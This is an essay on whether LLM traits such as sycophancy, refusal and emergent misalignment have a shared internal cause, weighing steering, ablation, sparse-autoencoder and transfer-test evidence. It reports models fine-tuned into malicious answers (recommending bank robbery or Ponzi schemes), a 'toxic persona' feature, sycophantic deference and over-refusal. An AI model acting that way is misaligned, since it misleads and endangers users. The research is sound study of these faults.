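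Context makes a large difference to praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured whether models praised users more than the users' contributions and expected ability warranted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but in only 0.3% of replies about chemistry. The chemistry result alone would therefore be a misleading guide to how the model praises users in discussions of ethics. This difference doesn't by itself show that praise is two traits, because the models that praise most in one subject might also praise most in the other.

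Some evidence suggests that praise belongs with other forms of affirmation. Vennemeyer and colleagues regard excessive praise as an open expression of a tendency to flatter, and validation of users' feelings and choices as an indirect expression of the same tendency. Existing measures of that kind of validation predicted moderately well which replies contained excessive praise (AUROC 0.763), although topic may explain some of this, since discussions of moral problems could invite both behaviours.

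A trait name might also cover a mixture of other traits. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports that, in small models, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the extraversion direction. The results are preliminary and rely on cosine similarity, so they don't show that extraversion causes sycophancy.

For now, it seems best to measure factual deference and praise as separate traits. The models tested can change in one without changing much in the other, and neither steering nor disabling weights has revealed a common cause. Praise and emotional validation may still be a single trait. Separating deference from praise is provisional because none of these studies measured the two across many models or through successive stages of training.

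### Verdicts on sycophancy and refusal

On the pattern view, the angles between directions don't affect whether a model is sycophantic. If people's stereotype of a sycophant includes both giving in and overpraising, a model that does only one is an in-between case. But if models often do one without the other, the stereotype is less useful, and people have a practical reason to use a separate word for each.

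Inner-state theorists would disagree about sycophancy as they do about Model B, and those who require the same representation in every case would count it as at least two traits. By the same standard, refusal is a single trait only if some part of the shared core accounts for all eleven kinds of refusal. The change in that feature's label from malware to attached media is a reason to doubt this, because a feature can help cause many refusals without representing the same thing in each.

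On the shared-cause view, refusal is more plausibly a single trait than sycophancy is. Steering along very different directions seems to affect a common decision about whether to refuse, and the autoencoder results suggest that common features contribute to that decision. But different kinds of refusal may not increase or decrease together, even if they share this last step. For example, training might make a model better at recognising dangerous requests without changing how it responds to incomplete ones, so that only safety refusals would increase. If training instead lowered the threshold for refusing, every kind would increase.

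Even if all refusals shared a mechanism, they would not all be expressions of caution. A model that says it can't see an attached photograph is refusing a request, but it is not being cautious. Safety refusals and over-refusals are more likely to express caution, and a model that became more cautious should produce more of both.

On the network view, we still need to know whether praise in one reply makes deference more likely in the next. Vennemeyer and colleagues could not have detected this influence because they measured praise in isolated completions. If the influence is strong, praise and deference would tend to rise together in long conversations but vary independently in short tests.

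## Whether changing a trait in one setting changes it in others

If a developer trains a model to stop overpraising essays and it also stops echoing people's politics, the two behaviours probably have something in common inside the model, since none of the training examples concerned politics. Checking for this kind of transfer is the most direct test of a shared cause that researchers currently have. It follows the logic of Evans's test, in which someone who corrects her understanding of a word in one sentence corrects it in others too. Researchers can run it without first finding the cause or interpreting the angle between two directions.

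The best-studied cases of transfer are ones in which training on a narrow task made a model worse in general.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is roughly one that acts against the interests of the people it should serve. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

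Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of these subjects made it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct ones did not. They tested the models with 44 prompts on other matters and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

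Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer it tries, also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented.

Damage from fine-tuning can't explain all of these results, though it might make a model say alarming things more or less at random. A 14-billion-parameter model that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

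If giving bad advice about cars and recommending bank robbery were as separate as Model B's three kinds of flattery, training on one would not have affected the other. The spread is therefore evidence against wholly separate mechanisms, but it is consistent with either a single common cause or a network of linked tendencies. In such a network, carelessness about the user's safety might make a model more callous, and callousness might make it more likely to suggest a crime, so strengthening the first tendency would strengthen the others.

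Misalignment also spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations while reading a question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. So where misalignment appears depends partly on how the model already represented the questions. The kind of misbehaviour varies too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight misaligned behaviours separately across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways, which a single misalignment score would hide.

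### A direction shared by several models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for something the fine-tuned models had in common. They extracted a direction from one fine-tuned model by subtracting its mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. When they ablated the same direction in models fine-tuned on other datasets, those models became more aligned.

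*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the directions extracted from different fine-tuned models were very similar, with cosines above 0.8 at all but four layers. The paper notes that all the models began as copies of one released model. The similarity between the directions therefore shows that different datasets changed the same model in similar ways, but not whether an unrelated model would have changed that way too.

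Soligo and colleagues also studied models in which fine-tuning had changed almost nothing. They used adapters, small sets of added weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights fixed. The smallest kind, a rank-one adapter, consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. It alters a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

For an input x, the adapter adds (a · x) b to the matrix's output. The list a determines how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and b is the direction it adds. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the adapter adds (0, 6) for an input of (3, 5). A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million weights, while its rank-one adapter has only 8,192. One such adapter on a single matrix can be enough to cause emergent misalignment.

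The vector b was almost at right angles to the misalignment direction that Soligo and colleagues had extracted from the activations, with a cosine of only 0.04, although the effects of the two converged in later layers. The adapter seems to start a process that leads later layers to produce the misalignment direction. A direction that accompanies misaligned answers can therefore be an intermediate step that occurs downstream of the change that training made.

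With a rank-one adapter, all the new misbehaviour depends on one number, a · x, so it has a shared cause by construction. The original model need not have had a shared cause, since a single direction can switch on all three of Model B's mechanisms at once. We still need to explain why training on one subject would produce an adapter that affects the others.

### Why training finds the general solution

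*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, an ICLR 2026 paper, offers an explanation. Its experiments show that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming misaligned in general. The researchers achieved this by adding a training penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Applying such a penalty to questions outside the training task helps keep the model's answers to them close to its original ones.

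A narrow solution and a general one both exist, each with its own direction in the model's activations. The general solution fitted the training examples better, held up better when the researchers disturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. Ordinary fine-tuning ends up at the general solution because that solution is more efficient and more stable, even though the narrow one would also work.

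This is better evidence of a common factor than the spread alone, as Models A and B show. Suppose training has to raise flattery about essays by 3 units. In Model B, it can raise the essay mechanism by 3 and leave the other two unchanged. This change, (3, 0, 0), has length 3. Raising all three mechanisms, (3, 3, 3), would have a length of about 5.2 and no added benefit on the essay examples, so the narrow change is more efficient. In Model A, training only has to raise the single state by 3, which raises flattery in every setting. To limit the change to essays, training would also have to teach the model to recognise essays and cancel the effect everywhere else.

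Misalignment resembles Model A in this respect. But a network of mutually reinforcing tendencies could also resemble Model A, because changing one tendency alone would require counteracting its influence on the others.

Because a narrow solution exists, a change that fails to spread is also ambiguous. If training on essays left a model's political flattery unchanged, flattery in the two settings might have separate causes, or the training might have bypassed a shared cause.

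### Persona features

To look for the common factor, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on text from the model's original training data. They measured which features became more active on the 44 test prompts after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 whose activity rose most. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

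One of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Its activity rose in every emergently misaligned model they examined, enough to separate these models perfectly from the aligned ones. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

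Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a character because that makes the bad advice more likely, and that this makes the character's other habits more likely too. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the notes they wrote before answering.

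In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

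If this explanation is right, a persona is a shared cause of many kinds of bad behaviour, but it isn't the only one. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. The ten features were more similar to one another than random features would be, but they were not equivalent. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour quite matched that produced by any single feature, so each model's behaviour probably came from a mixture of features.

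Reversing the training also gave evidence of separate parts. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and retrained it briefly on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so that habit must have depended partly on something other than what caused the general misbehaviour.

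### Signs of more than one mechanism

Other researchers have found limits to how widely the direction is shared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared directions from models trained on a wider range of data. Directions from models trained on requests for advice or general conversation were similar to one another, but their cosines with directions from models trained on code were low and sometimes negative. The researchers then removed a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, using one extracted from an insecure-code model trained from the same starting model. This made the medical model more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned.

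Soligo and colleagues used a fairly narrow group of datasets, all in the form of advice, so the shared direction they found may reflect that format as well as misalignment. This is a serious objection to the claim that one direction underlies emergent misalignment in general.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hunter makes the more radical claim that there are several independent kinds of misalignment. Hunter compared steering vectors from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained by three groups. Two vectors for bad medical advice, from separate groups, had a cosine similarity of 0.85. The similarity was 0.75 between the vectors for financial and sports advice, and 0.41 between those for the other two models, one trained on replies full of profanity and the other on malicious replies. The medical pair's average direction was 100.2 degrees from the last pair's, and Hunter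 calculates that the two shared only 5.6% of their variance.

The post is a self-described late draft that has not been peer reviewed. Its conclusion rejects any shared core, which conflicts with a passage that mentions a dominant shared component explaining 60 to 80% of the similarity between the vectors. The comparison uses only one training run per condition. Hunter trained the malicious model and the profanity model, the latter on questions about random Wikipedia topics, while other groups trained the advice models. Part of the angle between the vectors may come from these differences in training.

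Two directions can have the same effect even if their cosine is negative, just as perpendicular ones can. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a negative cosine but lead to the same harm if only the first number contributes to harm. This counts against Hunter's argument that a common core would have made the vectors' cosines positive.

The steering results are also hard to interpret. Vectors from Hunter's two models were 57 to 64% effective on another group's advice models, but that group's vectors were only 12 to 15% effective on Hunter's models. Adding a vector to a model that already misbehaves might strengthen its existing fault or give it a second one. Ablation, as in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, is more informative because it can show whether a model's misbehaviour depended on the direction.

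Two models may use the same parts differently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five heads most closely associated with misalignment were in the same places in all three versions. Some overlap is unsurprising, since all three versions started from the same weights. The paper treats a head's function and its location as separate questions.

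### From induced traits to ordinary ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns traits that researchers created by fine-tuning. A few thousand examples that share one flaw may well push a model along a single direction. Ordinary training uses many kinds of data in several stages, and could build a trait such as sycophancy piece by piece, with a different mechanism for each setting. The persona features show that fine-tuning can exploit a structure the model already had, but that structure may not be what produces faults in models that haven't been fine-tuned this way.

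Wang and colleagues report a case where a model's existing faults became more frequent without spreading into broader misalignment. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. Before any further fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because of a few specific faults, such as recommending suicide to users who asked about a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the score, in some cases tripling it, but most of the bad answers were still of the same few kinds. Fine-tuning the same model on bad advice made it misaligned much more broadly.

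To test an ordinary trait, researchers would weaken it in one setting and measure it in settings left out of training. Suppose a released model flatters users in 80% of conversations about each of three topics: essays, facts and politics. The researchers train it on fair comments about essays until it flatters writers only 20% of the time. The model resembles Model A if its rates for facts and politics also fall to about 20%, and Model B if they stay at 80%. A result in between could come from linked tendencies, or from a shared cause that works alongside local ones.

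As a control, the researchers should give another copy of the model the same amount of training on its own ordinary replies, in case any further training reduces flattery. They should also check that the trained model still praises good essays and agrees with users who are right, since a model that had become negative about everything would also flatter less. They should then repeat the experiment in reverse, training on politics and testing on essays. They could also add a penalty that confines the change to the trained setting and measure how much harder the training becomes. A large increase in difficulty would suggest that the settings have something in common, even if the effect of ordinary training did not spread between them.

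Another test is needed to tell whether different kinds of flattery encourage one another, as in a network, or share a common cause. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so one kind of flattery can encourage another only while the model is processing a conversation. Researchers could test for political flattery in fresh conversations and in ones where the model has already commented on an essay. If political flattery falls only when the model has already commented on an essay, its earlier replies are probably the link. A fall in both settings would fit a common cause better, although the tendencies could still influence each other inside the model as it writes a single reply.

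### Transfer tests on sycophancy

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment for sycophancy about facts. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), an early example, trained a model to give the same answer to a multiple-choice question whether or not the user suggested a wrong one. The researchers then tested it with misleading influences left out of the training, such as a user asking "Are you sure?", worked examples with wrong answers, and the order of the options. They measured how much more often the model gave the answer an influence favoured than it did without that influence. The average across the held-out influences and tasks fell from 43% to 27%. For a control model, trained on its own answers without the misleading suggestions, the average fell only to 38%, so most of the improvement came from the training against suggestions.

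This is real transfer from a tendency the model already had. But a model swayed by the order of a list of options isn't pleasing anyone, so the common factor across the settings may be a susceptibility to irrelevant cues, with sycophancy as one result.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) supports this interpretation with evidence from inside models. Across six types of misleading cue, tested mostly in multiple-choice questions, the researchers found that the attention heads behind the models' responses existed before any training as an assistant. Later training changed when and how strongly the models used them. The researchers also took two pairs of models, each with one version from before a final stage of reinforcement learning and one from after it, and swapped the attention in six middle layers within each pair. Each version then moved most of the way towards the other's susceptibility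 to suggested answers. The paper proposes that one intervention on these heads might reduce several biases, but the intervention would have to distinguish correct cues from wrong ones, and the method the researchers tried could not.

More recent training methods show transfer across subjects. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models from Google's Gemma and Gemini families on three sets of questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. The models then resisted wrong suggestions more often on MMLU, which was not part of the training. This is evidence that the behavior has one cause across many subjects, but it is little evidence about other kinds of flattery, because the user's suggestion took the same form throughout.

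Shapira and colleagues also varied the form of pressure. They had disabled 1,000 weights in each of two models, using examples where the user endorsed a wrong answer or doubted a right one. The table shows how often the models gave in before and after this change, under conditions that differed from those examples.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
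| Questions from a new dataset | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| More natural wording | 54.2% | 35.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| User hopes for a particular answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| User gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size made almost no difference. Performance on general tasks also stayed close to normal, so the fall was not a side effect of broad damage. This is good evidence that deference about facts has a cause that operates across subjects, wordings and several kinds of pressure. But the effect did not consistently carry over to feedback or validation, which is the comparison that matters most for whether sycophancy is a single broad trait. Shapira and colleagues also disabled weights rather than retraining the models,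 so their experiment differs somewhat from the one described above.

Ordinary training provides a rougher comparison because it doesn't target a particular kind of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured several kinds at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, sharply increased validation of users and indirectness in every model family. Acceptance of the user's framing of a question hardly changed in most models. But it was already high beforehand and had less room to rise, so the difference is only modest evidence that these kinds of sycophancy have separate causes.

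Training a model for another trait can also change how sycophantic it is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the researchers used reinforcement learning to make models show more or less of 20 randomly chosen values. A neutrally trained model agreed with users inappropriately 37.9% of the time. Emphasising "self-expression" led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it did, while the reverse was true for "intellectual objectivity". The researchers attribute these differences to the scoring instructions for each value, some of which reward or penalise agreement. If so, the training acted on sycophancy directly, and the differences aren't evidence of transfer between traits. A test of essays, facts and politics would likewise need to check that the examples about essays don't also teach the model when to agree.

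## What failing to find a direction shows

Difference in means always returns a vector, so researchers who report finding no trait direction have usually found one that doesn't work. A vector for flattery, for example, may fail to separate new flattering replies from plain ones, or steering with it may change nothing or wreck the model's output. This may be because no single internal state produces the trait, but a search can also fail to find a state that exists. The trait can also be real without such a state.

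### How a search can miss a single state

Researchers can miss a direction by looking in the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took prompts whose answer was "London" and tried to steer two small models towards "Paris". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on either model. It worked at later layers, such as layer 22 of 26 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. But no layer is best for everything. In another model, a refusal direction separated its examples almost perfectly at the middle layer.

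The activations may also come from the wrong tokens. Suppose a state shifts the activation at each of a reply's 100 tokens by 0.2, against random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads only the last token would have an AUROC of about 0.56, hardly better than guessing. If the variation at different tokens is independent, averaging over all 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. But averaging can also hide a state that affects only one token. If the state shifts the activation at that token by 3, the AUROC is 0.98 there and only 0.58 after averaging.

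*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 18 ways of combining tokens in three open models, using 17 properties of text such as toxicity and deference. For the six properties of middling difficulty, the best method beat the common practice of reading only the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 in AUROC. The formula for the direction mattered more. Across all 17 properties, changing the formula altered the average AUROC by about 0.15, roughly nine times as much as switching from the last token to the best method did. The study tested properties of text the models read, not traits of the models, but a search for a trait involves the same choices of tokens and formula.

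A search can also fail because its examples are poor. If they differ in some irrelevant way, the direction may track that difference and not work on new examples. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem in probes that estimated how well language learners wrote. The probes' performance fell by 37.9% on texts unlike those in training, apparently because they had relied on language and topic. Having too few examples can also cause a search to fail. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that directions from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical.

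A model may also encode a state nonlinearly, in a way that no single direction can capture. For example, a model might flatter when two of its activations have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and answer plainly at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, could classify every reply correctly by multiplying the two activations.

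Nonlinear probes sometimes find more than linear ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's activations before it began to write to predict whether it would answer correctly. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. For models answering in the ordinary way, the nonlinear probe added little or nothing.

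In Billa's tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small network recovered the answers to geography prompts from one layer's activations every time, while the model's own output step, applied directly to that layer, recovered only 28%. But Billa trained the network for this task and left the output step unchanged, so a trained linear probe might have closed much of the gap.

A direction can even reverse its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual answers to yes/no questions from non-factual ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the readings for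 factual and non-factual answers swapped. In separate experiments, steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

If flattery worked like this, flattering replies might score 2 points higher than plain ones early in a conversation and 2 points lower later. A researcher who mixed early and late replies equally would find an average difference of zero. This may not count as a single state, because a code that needs two decoding rules fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals reflect the role the model is playing. The readings swung back and forth when the model argued both sides of a question, and changed much less after it told an openly fictional story.

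### Directions that work only sometimes

A direction that works on average can still fail on many inputs. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with directions for 36 behaviours and attitudes. On about a third of the questions, steering moved the model's preference away from the intended answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 datasets.

Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. In Model A, every pair would differ in the same direction, so each difference would have a cosine of 1 with the average. In Model B, pairs about essays, facts and politics would differ by (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), each with a cosine of only 0.58 with the average. Separate mechanisms therefore lead to low cosines, but so can noisy examples or a nonlinear code. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors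 in Language Models*, favours the nonlinear explanation. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model, so it can't rule out the other explanations.

Two methods can also disagree about the same model. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for the Big Five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using both difference in means and sparse autoencoder features. They steered the model up or down on each trait while it gave advice about everyday situations. The table shows how often, among usable replies, the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait.

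| Trait | No steering | Difference in means, up / down | Autoencoder feature, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 81% / 42% | 78% / 63% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 72% / 76% | 90% / 83% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 30% / 14% | 66% / 40% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 93% / 13% | 44% / 10% |
| Openness | 52% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 52% |

The difference in means lowered extraversion and conscientiousness whichever way the researchers steered. Its figures for neuroticism mean little, because only 14% and 28% of the replies were usable. Someone who had tried only this method would have reported failure for all three traits, although autoencoder features could control them. The difference in means had a larger effect than those features on agreeableness and openness. The comparison is slightly unfair to the difference in means, because the researchers applied it at the layers where they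 had found their chosen features.

A failed steering experiment also doesn't show that the information is missing. In Agarwal's tests, most steering effects were close to zero, even for properties that probes detected easily. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports that personas labelled "Chinese" and "Emoji" were easy to steer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while refusal and frustration were harder. More flexible methods don't always help. A nonlinear probe did about 50% better at strengthening the Chinese persona but otherwise had much the same strengths and weaknesses as a linear one.

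### Real traits with no single state

In Model B, even a perfect search would find no single state behind the flattery, because each setting has its own mechanism. A tendency may also depend on something outside the network. Suppose an assistant keeps notes about its users between conversations, and its note on one of them is "dislikes criticism". It reads the note before every reply and praises whatever this user writes. Researchers who examine the underlying model without the notes will find nothing unusual. A company's system prompt or a search tool that mostly returns the user's own articles could have the same effect. Loi similarly allows for causes on the user's side of the conversation.

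On the pattern view, the assistant is sycophantic towards this user as long as it keeps the note. It would be misleading to say the same of the underlying model, which behaves differently without the note. Anyone who attributes a trait should therefore say whether it belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its prompt, tools and memory.

### How far a null result should change the odds

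Some invented figures show how to weigh these possibilities. Suppose researchers think a unified state is as likely as not, so they give it a probability of 0.5. Their method finds such a state 60% of the time when there is one, and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when there isn't. They search and find nothing. The probability that there is a unified state is then

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

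Out of 1,000 such models, 500 would have a unified state, and the search would miss it in 200 of them. The other 500 would have no unified state, and the search would find nothing in 450 of them. So in 200 of the 650 searches that found nothing, or 31%, the model would have a unified state.

Suppose also that broad testing has shown that the model flatters users in many settings. On the pattern view, this is enough to make it sycophantic, even though the probability of a unified state has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. On the shared-cause view, the model has a general sycophancy trait only if one factor helps produce all this flattery. If the unified state would be that factor, the probability that the model has the trait also falls from 0.5 to 0.31. An inner-state theorist who requires a single representation should make the same revision, but one who accepts fragmented storage has less reason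 to.

How much a null result lowers the probability of a unified state depends on how reliably the search finds such states. If the method found 95% of them, the same null result would lower the probability to 0.05. If it found only 20%, the probability would fall to 0.47. A second failed search would lower the original 0.31 to 0.16 if its errors were independent of the first search's. Two searches that use the same layer and examples will probably fail together, so repeating a search adds little evidence unless something about it changes.

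The false-positive rate matters too. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a very flexible probe can succeed regardless of what the model represents. Suppose a probe finds 90% of unified states but also reports one in 60% of the models without one. Success would raise the probability of a unified state only to 0.6, compared with 0.86 for the original method. Failure would lower it to 0.2, further than failure with the original method would, because this probe misses only 10% of unified states.

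Agarwal found that neither linear nor nonlinear probes could detect hedging or causation much better than chance. But the nonlinear probe may have done badly because it overfit its 1,400 training examples.

To estimate a method's hit rate, researchers could plant traits in models and count how often colleagues who don't know what was planted find them. Planting each trait with a rank-one adapter would guarantee that it had a shared cause. Planted traits may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so the estimate would probably be too high.

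### Behaviour that varies with the situation

A search may also fail because the behaviour changes from one setting to another, but the model may still have the trait. In 1995, the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that the way a person varies across situations can itself be stable. They described this variation with if–then profiles, which specify what a person does in each kind of situation. For example, one employee may be outspoken with colleagues and timid with managers, while another is the reverse. The two might speak up equally often overall, but anyone who knew their profiles could predict which of them would challenge a manager.

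A model can have a profile too. Suppose it flatters users in 80% of conversations about essays, 10% of those about facts and 30% of those about politics, an average of 40%. If a new set of prompts gives 78%, 12% and 30%, the variation looks stable. If it gives 20%, 70% and 30%, the average is still 40%, but the first pattern probably came from the choice of prompts.

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave language-model agents the same personality prompts in four kinds of dialogue: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a museum fire, and comforting someone who was upset. Each agent talked to a partner with no personality prompt. Ratings by a language model showed clearer differences between high and low levels of a trait in small talk and the museum task than in the other two.

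Behaviour also varied between tasks. In the museum task, agents told to be anxious and moody reached agreement 90% of the time, compared with 30% for those told to be calm. In the refund dispute, the anxious and moody agents reached agreement 0% of the time and the calm ones 10%. Agents told to be agreeable reached agreement more often than disagreeable ones in both tasks, at 90% compared with 70% in the museum task and 20% compared with 0% in the refund dispute.

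Han and colleagues interpret these results through Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a range of momentary states with a stable average, and attributes much of the variation to goals and circumstances. They conclude that the agents were adapting to context rather than merely being inconsistent. This is plausible but not well established. The paper doesn't give the number of dialogues, and every agreement rate is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only ten per condition, which would make the difference between 0% and 10% a single dialogue. To show an if–then profile, the researchers would also have to find the same pattern in a fresh set of dialogues. Since the traits came from prompts, the results concern how a model plays a described character, which may differ from its own tendencies.

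Zhang and colleagues based their study on the psychologist David Funder's "personality triad", which holds that persons, situations and behaviour must be understood together. In their version, the "person" is an internal representation. To find one for each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, one high in the trait and one low. Both reactions in a pair were to the same situation, so that differences between situations would not affect the contrast. The extraversion feature was active in 429 of the 500 extraverted reactions and 110 of the introverted ones, and the gap was almost as large after they reworded the texts.

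Steering the model towards extraversion improved its performance on tests of expressive skill and perspective taking, but made it worse at managing details. One feature can therefore have opposite effects on different tasks, so behaviour that varies with the situation may still have a single cause.

The study covered only one model, and its bar for selecting features was low, since a feature could qualify by clearly changing the replies to just one test question. The researchers also averaged the advice results over many situations, so they didn't test whether the model had a stable profile.

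### Conditional, masked and missing traits

When a model flatters people in some conversations and not in others, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have a conditional trait, such as flattering people about their writing but not about facts. It may have a general trait that a stronger influence hides in some conversations. Or it may have no such trait, and some of its replies just happen to be flattering.

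Philosophers say a disposition is masked when it is present but something stops it from showing, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. An instruction to criticise harshly could mask a model's sycophancy in the same way. The model might flatter users in 80% of conversations without the instruction and 10% with it, whatever the topic.

A conditional trait has no such influence to remove. The model keeps flattering people about essays but not about facts under a wide range of prompts, so the condition belongs in the description of the trait. If the rate of flattery instead varies widely when researchers reword a prompt without changing its meaning, there may be no trait to describe. Ma and colleagues give an example from questionnaires, where a model rated its own neuroticism differently in response to statements with the same meaning.

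Whether an instruction counts as a mask or a condition depends partly on people's purposes. If a company always instructs its model to be critical, its customers never see flattery and have little reason to call the product sycophantic. A developer who wants to use the same model without that instruction needs to know about the flattery it suppresses.

Masking can also cause a null result. A researcher who searches only while the model is instructed to be blunt will have few flattering replies to learn from, so failing to find a direction would be very weak evidence against the trait. If she already has a direction that works in ordinary conversations, she can measure activations along it while the model is being blunt. High values would suggest that the tendency is still active and that something later in the network overrides it. But they could also reflect the concept of flattery rather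 than the tendency to flatter, particularly if the instruction mentions flattery.

### What a researcher may still claim

If a search fails to find a direction, a researcher can still make claims based on the model's behaviour in the settings she tested. A model's rate of overpraise on a large random sample of weak essays predicts its rate on similar essays, whatever mechanism causes it. A profile that has remained accurate on new prompts supports predictions about more prompts of the same kinds. These predictions assume only that the model, its instructions and its tools stay the same.

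A null result also takes some support away from predictions about untested settings. Suppose a model flatters people about their essays. Using invented figures again, suppose the chance that it also flatters them about politics is 90% if a unified state produces its flattery and 40% otherwise. Before the search, when a unified state was as likely as not, the overall chance was 65%. The null result makes a unified state less likely, which lowers the overall chance to about 55%.

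Failing to find a direction also matters on the pattern view, which doesn't require a trait to have any particular inner state. Someone who tested only essays but called the model sycophantic in general was predicting that it would also be sycophantic in other settings, and that prediction now has less support.

Plans that rely on a single state lose more support. A developer has less reason to expect that one probe will detect flattery everywhere, or that retraining the model on essays will also change how it talks about politics. She can still check the effect of retraining with a transfer test, which doesn't require a direction.

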